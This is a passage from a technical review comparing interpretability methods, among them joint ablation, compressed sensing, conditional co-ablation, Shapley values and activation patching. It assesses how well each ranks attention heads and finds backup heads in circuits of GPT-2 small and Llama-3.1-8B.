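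*ProxySPEX* applies this to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. It tests the model on the high-school US history section of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It treats three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group, it measures accuracy on 120 questions under 5,000 random ablations, which takes about two and a half hours on one graphics card. It keeps the remaining 111 questions for testing.

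The two baselines were the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and best-of-N, which took whichever of 5,000 random sets of heads of the required size scored best on the 120 questions. Keeping the heads that *ProxySPEX* selected gave higher test accuracy than keeping those selected by either baseline, in all three layer groups and at all three levels of pruning.

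The paper plots these accuracies but does not state the size of the lead in the text. With 111 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of four or five percentage points, so a small lead at any one level would be weak evidence. The consistency of the lead across nine comparisons is better evidence, although the three levels within a layer group share the same fitted formula and questions.

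The experiment compares two ways of analysing joint ablations. It doesn't show whether either one prunes better than single ablation, because it didn't include single ablation as a baseline. That would have taken only 97 runs per layer group instead of 5,000.

*ProxySPEX* also reports how much of the fitted variation comes from individual heads, from interactions within a layer and from interactions between layers. The share from interactions, especially those within a layer, was much larger in the deeper groups. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so their interactions must arise later, for instance when an MLP responds to their combined output or when two heads supply the same information.

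Some of the within-layer interaction may come from the ablation method, which scales up the remaining heads in a layer to compensate for the removed ones. If 16 of 32 heads are left, each is scaled by two. Removing a head therefore changes the effect of every other head in its layer, which creates an interaction even between unrelated heads. This rescaling happens at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain why the interaction's share grows in later layers. But because the figures are shares, they would also grow if the individual effects of heads were smaller in those layers.

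### Compressed sensing with a few heads missing

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* treats interactions between heads as noise. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of them are close to zero. In principle, finding $k$ important heads among $N$ takes a number of runs proportional to $k\log(N/k)$, which can be far below $N$.

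The study applies the Lasso to runs that each remove a few heads. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K mathematics problems, it uses 100 runs, each with about 2% of the 1,024 heads removed. A balanced design removes every head about equally often, in this case only twice. With 100 runs, the Lasso can give non-zero weights to at most about 100 heads, so it produces a shortlist and leaves most heads unranked.

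This is the only study in the group with a single-ablation baseline on whole heads. The baseline, called "one-shot greedy", zeroes each head alone and selects the five that lower performance most. A full greedy search repeats the tests after each choice. The table shows how far performance fell when the top five heads from each method were removed together. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks, and the other two tasks ask the model for swear words and rhymes.

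| Task | Greedy (5,120 runs) | Single ablation (1,024 runs) | Regression, one result (100–200 runs) | Regression, average over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| MBPP | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 |

The study compares the methods using results from a single regression run, in which the regression appears about as good as single ablation on mathematics and code. The regression's averages over several random seeds, which the study reports elsewhere, are lower on all four tasks. Using these averages, single ablation did more damage than the regression on three of the four.

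Swearing is the exception, though single ablation still found the right head. All four versions of the search (the regression had two sampling designs) ranked head 11.2 first, and removing it alone lowered the swearing score by 81.8. Removing it along with single ablation's other four choices lowered the score by only 59.9, so removing those four seems to have partly reversed the drop. The task had only twelve prompts, so different prompts could easily change the result.

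Joint ablation also saves less computation than the run counts suggest. The study recommends trying 100, 200 and 300 runs with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads removed, then keeping the setting that finds the heads whose removal does the most damage. Running all nine combinations from scratch takes 1,800 runs, more than single ablation needs. Even if the larger run counts reuse runs from the smaller ones, the search takes 900 runs.

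The two methods often chose different heads. With 100 runs, the regression recovered a third of the top five heads in single ablation's GSM8K ranking, and with 300 runs it recovered 53%. For the top two, the figures were 50% and 67%. According to the study, the rankings differ because only two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, matter much, and the order of the rest is largely noise. Removing just those two lowers performance by 35 points. Agreement also rises with more runs, as expected if the regression is a noisy estimate of roughly the same score. The two scores should be similar because 98% of the heads are active in each run. The extra heads on the regression's lists are therefore poor evidence that it finds heads that single ablation misses.

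### The direct comparison with ProxySPEX

The compressed-sensing study also compared its regression with *ProxySPEX* on GSM8K. Each method picked five heads, and the study removed them from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Heads searched | Runs | Fall in GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProxySPEX* | 96 | 500 | 41.9 |
| Linear regression | 1,024 | 300 | 41.1 |
| Linear regression | 1,024 | 100 | 34.1 |

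*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* concludes that modelling interactions is unnecessary for finding a few important heads. The regression searched over ten times as many heads with fewer runs. But *ProxySPEX* had a tenth of its usual 5,000 runs for a group of three layers, because of limited computing power. Having fewer runs probably hurt *ProxySPEX* more than it would hurt a linear method, because *ProxySPEX* has far more terms to estimate.

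Restricting the search to the 96 heads in layers 14 to 16 helped *ProxySPEX*, because both of the important heads are in those layers. It's hard to say what net effect these two departures from a fair test had.

The regression's result is also uncertain. The comparison gives a fall of 41.1 points for 300 runs, but another table in the same study gives an average of 52.4 with the same model, dataset and number of runs, and the study doesn't explain the difference. The regression is level with the other method on the first figure and well ahead on the second. Single ablation was not included in this comparison, but its fall of 47.9 points in the earlier table is larger than either method's result here. Single ablation would have needed fewer than 100 runs on the 96 heads that *ProxySPEX* searched.

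### Whether interactions improve the ranking

Better predictions don't necessarily mean a better ranking, and the mathematics explains why. *ProxySPEX* lists formulas for converting its interaction terms into other scores. Two of them are

$$\text{Banzhaf}_i = -2F(\{i\}), \qquad \varphi_i = -2\sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \text{ odd}}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

The Banzhaf value uses only the term for head $i$ itself. The Shapley value also uses terms for groups of three, five and so on, but neither value uses the terms for pairs. When the other head in a pair is active half the time, the pair's term raises head $i$'s contribution as often as it lowers it, so its effect averages to zero.

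With unlimited half-and-half samples, a linear regression therefore gives the same Banzhaf ranking as a formula that includes every interaction. With limited samples, modelling the interactions can help, because any variation the formula doesn't explain adds noise to the weights. The Lasso used 5,000 runs for 96 heads, so this noise should be fairly small and may not fully explain why *ProxySPEX* pruned better.

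A more likely reason is that *ProxySPEX* searches for the set of heads with the highest predicted accuracy, taking interactions into account, whereas the Lasso baseline ranks the heads and keeps those with the largest weights. If one of P, B and C must be removed, pruning by Banzhaf values wrongly removes C, as pruning by Shapley values does, while a search that includes the interaction removes B.

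This is the right choice for pruning, but it discards the backup. Somebody mapping a circuit would rather have P and B both ranked at the top, or ideally see the interaction between them. *ProxySPEX* provides such interactions, but its experiment on heads doesn't check them against a known circuit.

Shapley values can also fail a prediction test and still put features in a sensible order. *ProxySPEX* cites results from Kang and colleagues in which Shapley values for input features had an $R^2$ below zero, meaning they predicted the model's output worse than a constant would. The test masks removed about half the features, while Shapley values average over coalitions of every size and must add up to the full effect.

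The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they remove different fractions of the heads. *ProxySPEX* removes half the heads in a group, so redundant heads are often missing together. The compressed-sensing study removes about 2% of the heads, so any particular pair is missing in only about 1 run in 2,500. Its linear formula can work well when few heads are missing, even if interactions are strong when many are. But because it so rarely removes both heads in a pair, the study has almost no chance of finding heads that back each other up.

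The greedy search may have found a backup head by accident. On both GSM8K and a separate arithmetic dataset, it ranked head 18.18 third, after heads 16.21 and 15.13. Neither single ablation nor the regression ranked 18.18 in the top five on either dataset. A backup head would produce this pattern, but 18.18 may instead have had a moderate effect all along and narrowly missed the other lists. Measuring its effect before and after removing 16.21 and 15.13 would show which explanation is correct.

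## Finding the backup heads of a known circuit in GPT-2 small

To test whether a ranking finds backup heads, researchers need a circuit whose backups they already know. According to Gong and colleagues, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the only one with published backup-head labels. They used it to compare a new method, conditional co-ablation, with single ablation and several gradient scores. They cite Ghorbani and Zou, but none of their tables or appendices includes a Shapley baseline.

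They first measured how much the heads cover for one another. The margin between the two names' logits was 2.57 in the intact model. Zeroing different groups of heads lowered it by these amounts:

| Heads removed | Separate effects added together | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the name-movers alone leaves a margin of 2.29. Removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 while the name-movers are active and by 1.02 once they are gone. Adding up single-ablation scores would miss about half of the joint effect of all eleven heads.

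The documented backups supply only about half of the compensation. In the intact model, the name-movers contribute 2.52 directly to the margin, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads, which include the two negative name-movers, −0.77. Removing the name-movers raises the backups' contribution by 1.11, to 1.68, and that of the other heads by 1.17, to 0.39. With the name-movers and backups all removed, eleven heads in total, the model still keeps about half of its original margin.

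### How conditional co-ablation works

The method needs a list of primary heads, here the three name-movers, and ranks every other head by how much its effect grows when the primaries are missing:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate head alone and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove all the primaries together and record the new logits.
4. With the primaries still missing, remove each candidate in turn and measure how much the output changes from step 3.
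5. Subtract the step 2 result from the step 4 result, and rank the heads from the largest increase to the smallest.

If $R$ is the set of primaries and $z_A$ is the list of logits with the heads in $A$ removed, the score for head $u$ is

$$c_u = \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_R - z_{R \cup \{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\right).$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ turns a change in logits into a single number. For a change of $d_t$ in the logit of each token $t$, it is

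$$\mathcal{E}(d) = \sum_t p_t\,(d_t - \bar d)^2, \qquad \bar d = \sum_t p_t d_t,$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $t$. This is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. Subtracting $\bar d$ makes sense because raising every logit by the same amount doesn't alter the model's predictions.

In the earlier example with P, B and C, the backup B gets a positive score and the independent head C gets zero. A head that affects the output only through the primary heads gets a negative score, because its effect shrinks when they are missing.

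Ranking the 141 candidates takes 283 evaluations after the intact run, about twice as many as single ablation. The difference between the two logit changes, $(z_R - z_{R \cup \{u\}}) - (z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}})$, is exactly the sum of all interactions between $u$ and one or more of the primaries, measured from the intact model, so the method doesn't need to estimate each interaction separately.

### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

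Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to any score based on a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. They construct a model with a backup head $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$, both with an activation of 1. The output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,a_b\right] w,$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation, $w$ is some change in the logits, and $q$ is 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are not. Head $n$ doesn't appear in the formula at all.

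When $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so removing $b$ has no effect and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same is true of $n$, so every such score must be the same for both heads. When $q = 0$, the backup supplies all of $w$, so removing it removes $w$, while removing $n$ still has no effect.

The proof applies only to a perfectly dormant backup, which the IOI backups are not. Removing one of them lowers the margin by 0.046 on average in the intact model, and by 0.102 after the name-movers are removed. The proof also covers only measurements of one head at a time. A score that compares a head's activity with that of the primaries, or one based on what the head attends to, could still distinguish $b$ from $n$.

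### Results for the eight documented backups

Each ranking had to separate the eight backups from the 133 other candidates on 96 prompts. The figures below are averages over four sets of prompts. AtP* uses gradients to estimate how removing a head would change the margin. It repeats the calculation, blocking one layer's gradient at a time, so that opposing effects are less likely to cancel.

| Ranking | State of the model | ROC-AUC | Backups in top 8 | Backups in top 20 |
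|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 | 0 | 0 |
| AtP* | Intact | 0.665 | 0 | not reported |
| Removed-state effect | Primaries removed | 0.758 | 1 | 3 |
| Growth, pairwise version | Both | 0.927 | not reported | not reported |
| Growth (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Growth as a ratio | Both | 0.984 | 5.75 | 8 |

Comparing the intact state with the state where the primaries are removed matters more than how each is measured. The removed-state effect uses the same ablations as conditional co-ablation but doesn't subtract the intact-state effect, so heads that were already important stay near the top of the ranking. The same pattern holds for gradients. AtP* improved from 0.665 to 0.779 when Gong and colleagues computed it with the primaries removed, and to 0.938 when they also subtracted the intact score.

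The pairwise version removes one primary head at a time and adds up the resulting interactions, ignoring those that involve two or more primaries. It does nearly as well as the full method, so most of the useful information is in the pairwise interactions. Removing only one of the three name-movers also gives 0.94.

Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them gives the best result, placing all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues still use subtraction as their main method because it fits their theory and avoids dividing by very small numbers. They found the difference between the two versions statistically inconclusive ($p = 0.064$).

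All these figures are rough because there are only eight backups. The 95% confidence intervals for AUC are 0.885 to 0.986 for conditional co-ablation and 0.471 to 0.828 for AtP*. At conditional co-ablation's AUC of 0.941, a typical backup has about eight other heads ranked above it, so only half the backups are in the top eight.

Single ablation does poorly, but not as badly as the paper suggests. Its AUC of 0.603 means the backups rank slightly above the middle on average, although the paper describes them as near the bottom. A random ranking would place none of the eight in its top 20 about 28% of the time.

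The single-ablation baseline is also slightly unusual, because it ranks heads by $\mathcal{E}$, the size of the change in the whole output, rather than by the drop in the margin. For every backup, less than 1% of that change concerns the difference between the two names. Gong and colleagues don't report a ranking by the drop in the margin, which might do better or worse.

### Layer and ablation value

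All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, so a ranking can raise its full-model AUC just by favoring late layers. Of the 133 non-backups, 108 are in earlier layers. A ranking that put the last three layers first and ordered the heads within them at random would score 0.906, higher than any of the intact-model scores in the table.

Gong and colleagues checked for this by repeating the test within layers 9 to 11. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.909 and single ablation 0.691, so the method does much more than pick late heads. But moving all the earlier heads to the bottom of the single-ablation ranking would raise its AUC over all 141 candidates from 0.603 to 0.942, equal to conditional co-ablation's unadjusted score. The same adjustment would raise conditional co-ablation to 0.983.

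Such an adjustment is partly justified, because heads in layers 0 to 8 run before the first name-mover and can't respond to its removal. Two documented backups, 9.0 and 9.7, can't respond either. They run alongside name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0, so removing the name-movers doesn't change the backups' outputs. If the backups' effects grow, later parts of the model must be using those outputs differently.

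Much of single ablation's trouble comes from zero ablation, which was the default in these tests. The table shows backup recovery with four replacement values:

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The mean came from the head's activations at all token positions in the 96 prompts. The noise had the same mean and spread as those activations. For resampling and noise, each head kept the same random replacement in both states of the model, so a new draw couldn't be mistaken for growth.

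Switching from zero to mean ablation raises single ablation's result by 0.150, more than twice its gap to AtP* in the main comparison. This is probably due to the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. Zeroing an early head gives every later layer misleading input, which moves early heads up the ranking and backups down. Single-ablation scores under zero ablation tend to be higher in earlier layers, with a rank correlation of −0.328 between score and layer.

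Conditional co-ablation is less sensitive to the choice between zero and mean ablation, because the subtraction cancels any disturbance that is equally large in both states. It still leads by 0.221 under mean ablation, down from 0.338 under zero ablation. The smaller lead is probably the fairer estimate, because a researcher looking for circuit heads normally has little reason to prefer zeros.

### Whether the method finds backups or any disturbed head

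Conditional co-ablation could pick out heads that react to any serious damage. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. Using these sets as the primaries gave an average AUC of about 0.40. Using the four S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, and using the circuit's induction heads gave 0.359.

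The method therefore depends on knowing the right primary heads. Adding one unrelated head to the three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Anyone using the method on a new circuit would first have to identify the primary heads, and single ablation can understate their importance too.

LayerNorm doesn't explain the result either. Gong and colleagues recorded LayerNorm's divisors in the intact model and reused them in the ablated runs. This raised the AUC to 0.983. The backups kept about 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to a negative value. So rescaling mostly adds noise to the ranking, and removing it could be worthwhile in other studies that use joint ablation.

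### Labels made without a knockout

The main test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues got an AUC of 0.971 when they ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the margin grew, a method even closer to Wang and colleagues' procedure.

They therefore made a second set of labels using only the intact model:

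1. Find heads that attend from the final position to the correct name and whose weights tend to copy a name to the output.
2. Call the three with the largest direct contributions the primaries.
3. Set aside any others whose contributions come close to those of the primaries.
4. Call the rest dormant backups.

This picked out the same three name-movers and five dormant heads. Three of the five are documented backups, and the other two are heads 11.1 and 11.6. On these labels, single ablation scored 0.444 and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983. Across 20 variations of the procedure, single ablation scored between 0.394 and 0.483, and conditional co-ablation scored between 0.970 and 0.992.

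This is good evidence that conditional co-ablation's success isn't an artifact of the original labels. It is weaker evidence against single ablation, because the procedure selects only heads that contribute little directly in the intact model, and such heads tend to have small single-ablation scores. The set also has only five heads, three of which are in the first set.

### Finding the same heads without ablation

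The IOI backups can be found without ablation. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly the size of each head's output correlates with the size of the name-movers' outputs in the intact model. Ranking heads by this co-activation gave an AUC of 0.93 on the documented backups and 0.955 on the second set of labels. Ranking them by how much they attend to the correct name from the final position gave an AUC of 0.96 on the documented backups.

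These results don't contradict the proof, since co-activation compares a head with the primaries and attention patterns show what the head attends to. But much of both scores' accuracy comes from layer depth. Within layers 9 to 11, co-activation fell to 0.776 and attention to the correct name to 0.788, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation. The attention score also requires knowing what the circuit does, which researchers are often trying to find out.

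### Freezing the heads and completing the circuit

The recovered heads could match the labels without doing any repair. To check, Gong and colleagues removed the name-movers and held each method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. They also ran a circuit-completion test, which removes the name-movers from both the full model and a circuit and measures how much the margin falls in each. The difference between the two falls is the circuit's incompleteness.

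| Eight heads selected by | Documented backups among them | Margin lost when frozen | Incompleteness after adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads added | – | – | 0.474 |
| Documented labels | 8 | 0.57 | 0.300 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.236 |
| Removed-state effect | 1 | 0.03 | 0.181 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.403 |
| AtP* | 0 | 1.36 | 0.309 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.499 |

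The heads that conditional co-ablation selects clearly take part in the repair, and adding them halves the incompleteness. But neither test is a reliable way to identify backups. AtP* selects none of the eight documented backups, yet freezing its heads does more damage than freezing those backups, and its heads complete the circuit about as well. The removed-state effect finds one backup and has the lowest incompleteness of all.

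Negative name-movers could explain some of the large freezing losses. These heads lower the correct name's logit, but they lower it less when the name-movers are ablated. Freezing them would keep their effect at full strength. This is a guess, because Gong and colleagues don't list the heads that AtP* and co-activation selected. They do accept that a large freezing loss doesn't prove a good match.

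They rely more on a third test, which removes the name-movers together with each method's eight heads and compares the result with removing the name-movers and the documented backups. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.24 for random heads and 2.70 for AtP*. They call 0.99 a close match, which is generous because removing all eleven documented heads lowers the margin by only 1.30. Conditional co-ablation matched better on the predicted probabilities as a whole, with a divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

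### A gradual response

The backups appear to adjust steadily as the name-movers weaken, although the word "dormant" suggests that they switch on when a primary fails. Gong and colleagues turned down the name-movers in four equal steps, from full strength to zero, and measured the average effect of removing a documented backup at each stage. The effect rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

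*Every Ablation Is a Dose* predicts a line of this kind. It varies the signal from a core component along a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 carries no information about the answer and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Another component's contribution is then

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

with a fixed slope $\gamma_r$. A negative slope means that the component contributes more as the core signal weakens. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed this rule, and all seven had negative slopes.

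For ranking heads, the paper's view that this opposition is already present in the intact model is closer to the backup account than it sounds. In both, the head and the primary have a negative interaction $m$, and a score that involves removing the primary will detect it. They differ on whether the interaction could be found without removing anything. In four larger models, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that the size of the slope correlates (0.55 to 0.82) with how well the core's output weights line up with the other component's input weights, but it measured this for individual weight directions on a true-or-false task, not for IOI heads.

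### What the results imply for Shapley values

The proof about intact-model scores doesn't apply to Shapley values, because many of the coalitions they average over lack the primaries. If the primaries were treated as one player in the proof's example, the backup would get half the credit for $w$ and the irrelevant head would get none.

Shapley sampling also has an easier task in the IOI circuit than in the worst case described earlier, where a backup does nothing until all three primaries are gone. Removing a documented backup has an average effect of 0.046 with all three name-movers in place, 0.059 with one gone, 0.083 with two gone and 0.102 with all three gone. A random order can therefore capture part of this increase even if it removes only one or two name-movers before the backup.

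A Shapley ranking might improve on single ablation for some backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching one head at a time can hide heads in this circuit whose importance depends on other heads, or inflate their scores. If heads interacted only in pairs, a head's Shapley value would be the average of its single-ablation score and its contribution with every other head removed. A backup head that contributes more alone than in the intact model would therefore have a Shapley value higher than its single-ablation score.

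But a plain Shapley ranking would probably recover backups less well than conditional co-ablation. It gives credit for being important in general, so heads that matter in nearly every coalition, such as the S-inhibition heads, could rank above all the backups. The removed-state effect has this weakness, and subtracting the intact effect raised its AUC from 0.758 to 0.941. The equivalent for Shapley values would be to rank heads by

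$$\varphi_i - s(i),$$

the Shapley value minus the single-ablation score. This gap is the same for the primary P as for the backup B in the earlier example, which matters little if the primaries are already known. Nobody seems to have tried this on attention heads.

No published study appears to rank the IOI heads by Shapley value either. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses Shapley values on the IOI task, but it uses them to divide a single head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. Bouchaffra scores GPT-2's heads by entropy, not by their effect on a task.

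Aghilar and colleagues came closest, because their measurements of all 1,024 coalitions of ten IOI heads are enough for an exact Shapley calculation. For each head they report the lowest and highest marginal contributions and the contribution it makes alone, not the average. Because a Shapley value must lie between the lowest and highest contributions, the published numbers still settle part of the order:

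| Head | Role | Lowest contribution | Highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.366 | 1.130 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 1.815 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.274 | 1.270 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 1.509 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | −1.214 | 0.192 |

Name-mover 9.6 must have a lower Shapley value than each of the other four, but it wouldn't necessarily rank so low among all 144 heads. The eight backups weren't among the ten players, so they presumably stayed active in every coalition and compensated for 9.6 whenever it was missing. Excluding the backups as players lowers the scores of the heads they compensate for, so a fair Shapley test would have to include both the backups and those heads.

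Aghilar and colleagues say that their method separates redundant backup heads in this circuit. They describe the negative minimum for head 9.6 as consistent with backup behaviour, although 9.6 is a primary name-mover. Their clearest example of redundancy is duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5, which give the later heads the same signal by different routes. The three pairs of name-movers showed more synergy than redundancy on average (0.272 against 0.165), but this is again hard to interpret while the backups are active.

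The missing experiment would take little compute. Gong and colleagues ran the whole conditional co-ablation scan of GPT-2 small, with 48 prompts, in 5.7 seconds on one graphics card. At that speed, 1,000 full Shapley orderings would take about 50 minutes.

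## Redundant components in other circuits and models

Testing one component at a time also understates the importance of components elsewhere in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the Greater-Than circuit, which completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They scored the model by the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output with its average on prompts whose first year ends in 01.

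Removing MLP 1 alone (numbered from zero) lowered the score by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of their separate effects. MLPs 2 and 3 also overlap, with a joint effect 0.134 larger than the sum of their separate effects. The original account of this circuit describes its early MLPs mostly as a chain. MLP 0 fits that account, because removing any of the next three has less effect once MLP 0 is gone. Single ablation still captures about 80% of the joint effect of MLPs 1 and 2.

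### What patching one component measures

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the IOI heads by removing a head and by restoring it, which are both forms of activation patching. They also derive how the two scores are related. They consider one head and, separately, everything that reaches later layers without passing through it. Each can come from the normal prompt or the corrupted one, which gives four possible runs. Performance is $Y_{11}$ when both are normal, $Y_{10}$ when only the head is corrupted, $Y_{01}$ when only the head is normal, and $Y_{00}$ when both are corrupted.

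Removing the head from the normal run, or noising, measures $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$. Restoring it in the corrupted run, or denoising, measures $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. The two are related by

$$\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{10}}_{\text{removing}} = \underbrace{Y_{01}-Y_{00}}_{\text{restoring}} + \underbrace{\left(Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}\right)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

Researchers often read the left-hand side as the effect that flows through the head, but it also includes the head's interaction with the rest of the model. If we treat the head and the rest of the model as two players, the head's Shapley value is the average of the removing and restoring effects. The last column of this table gives that average for six IOI heads, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets where Vaidyanathan and colleagues report it.

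| Head | Role | Restoring | Removing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | 0.31 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | 0.30 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | 0.03 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 0.55 |

Scores from single removal can be badly misleading, as they are for name-mover 9.6. Removing it improves the logit difference by 0.473, so pruning harmful heads by this score would delete one of the three name-movers almost immediately. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 have the opposite problem, as heads in series do. They top the removal ranking but score almost nothing when restored. Averaging moves 9.6 up to eighth among the 26 circuit heads and keeps 8.6 and 5.5 in the top six, but it raises backup 9.0 only a little.

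The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\bar H$ is an average of the second derivatives of the performance measure. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts are nearly alike or when the later layers respond almost linearly.

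Their measurements fit this. In GPT-2 small, the rankings by removal and by restoration had a rank correlation of 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task whose prompts differ by one word. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 when it used new names with no repetition. On Greater-Than, it was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. On IOI in GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15.

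Choosing similar prompts makes the two rankings agree, but it can also hide part of the circuit. When the names are swapped, the corrupted prompt still repeats a name, and none of the four induction heads is in the top 26 of the removal ranking. Induction head 5.5 ranks second by removal when the corrupted prompt uses new names instead.

Interactions are also rare in some benchmark models. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Benchmarks like these would probably make single ablation and joint methods look equally good, even if one were better in a trained language model.

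### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, divide such dependencies into three types. They study edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input, instead of whole heads. In an AND gate the receiving component needs all of its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate the inputs contribute separately. With two equal inputs, the scores are:

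| Gate | Value with 0, 1 and 2 inputs | Removing one | Restoring one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ADDER | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removal therefore finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and restoration finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. The earlier pair X and Y forms an AND gate, while P and its backup B nearly form an OR gate.

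The Shapley value and the average of the effects of removing and restoring a component both give credit in all three cases. The average needs only two tests per component and doesn't dilute the credit in large redundant groups. In the earlier example of ten interchangeable heads, each head has an average of 1.25 and a Shapley value of 0.25.

Chen and colleagues tested combining removal and restoration in three existing search methods. ACDC tries removing one edge at a time and permanently drops those that make little difference. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. EdgePruning learns which edges to keep. In a toy transformer with an OR gate, the removal versions of ACDC and EdgePruning kept one of the two edges, and EAP kept neither. For each method, Chen and colleagues added a restoration version and combined it with the removal version. For EAP, they summed the estimated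 effects of removing and restoring each edge, which gives the same ranking as averaging them.

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on IOI, Greater-Than and a task about agreement between words. To measure completeness, they deleted each circuit from the model and checked how well the model still worked. If a circuit omits some backups, the model should keep some of its ability after the deletion. Deleting the combined circuits did more damage than deleting removal-only circuits of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP, as expected from the theory. They plot this difference but don't give an average. They compared the combined searches only with removal-only versions of the same searches, not with Shapley values or an exact single-ablation ranking.

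The combined searches also gave more consistent results over 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two runs disagreed fell by 21.8 for ACDC, 4.7 for EAP and 89.6 for EdgePruning. Chen and colleagues report only these reductions, so it isn't clear what share of the disagreement the combined searches removed.

When the circuits ran on their own, the combined versions generally performed about as well as the removal-only ones, since one working copy of each function is enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show the practical advantage of a more complete circuit.

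Many of the OR gates found in the IOI circuit seem to reflect real redundancy. For example, several induction heads feed the same S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads feed the same backup name-mover. AND gates usually join heads with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. But the proportions depend on the search method. ACDC found similar numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges, so these counts don't show how redundant the model is.

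Removing or restoring a head on its own fails to reveal some backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured scores of −0.361 for restoring head 11.2, a documented backup, and −0.359 for removing it, which put it near the bottom of both rankings. After they ablated the three name-movers, removing 11.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.24, so the head had become helpful. Restoring it in a corrupted run can't show this, because the restored output comes from a run in which the name-movers were working. A test can reveal such a backup only if it removes other heads and lets the backup respond. Shapley sampling and random joint ablation both do this, which is an advantage over averaging the two patching scores.

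### Small transformers trained to sort

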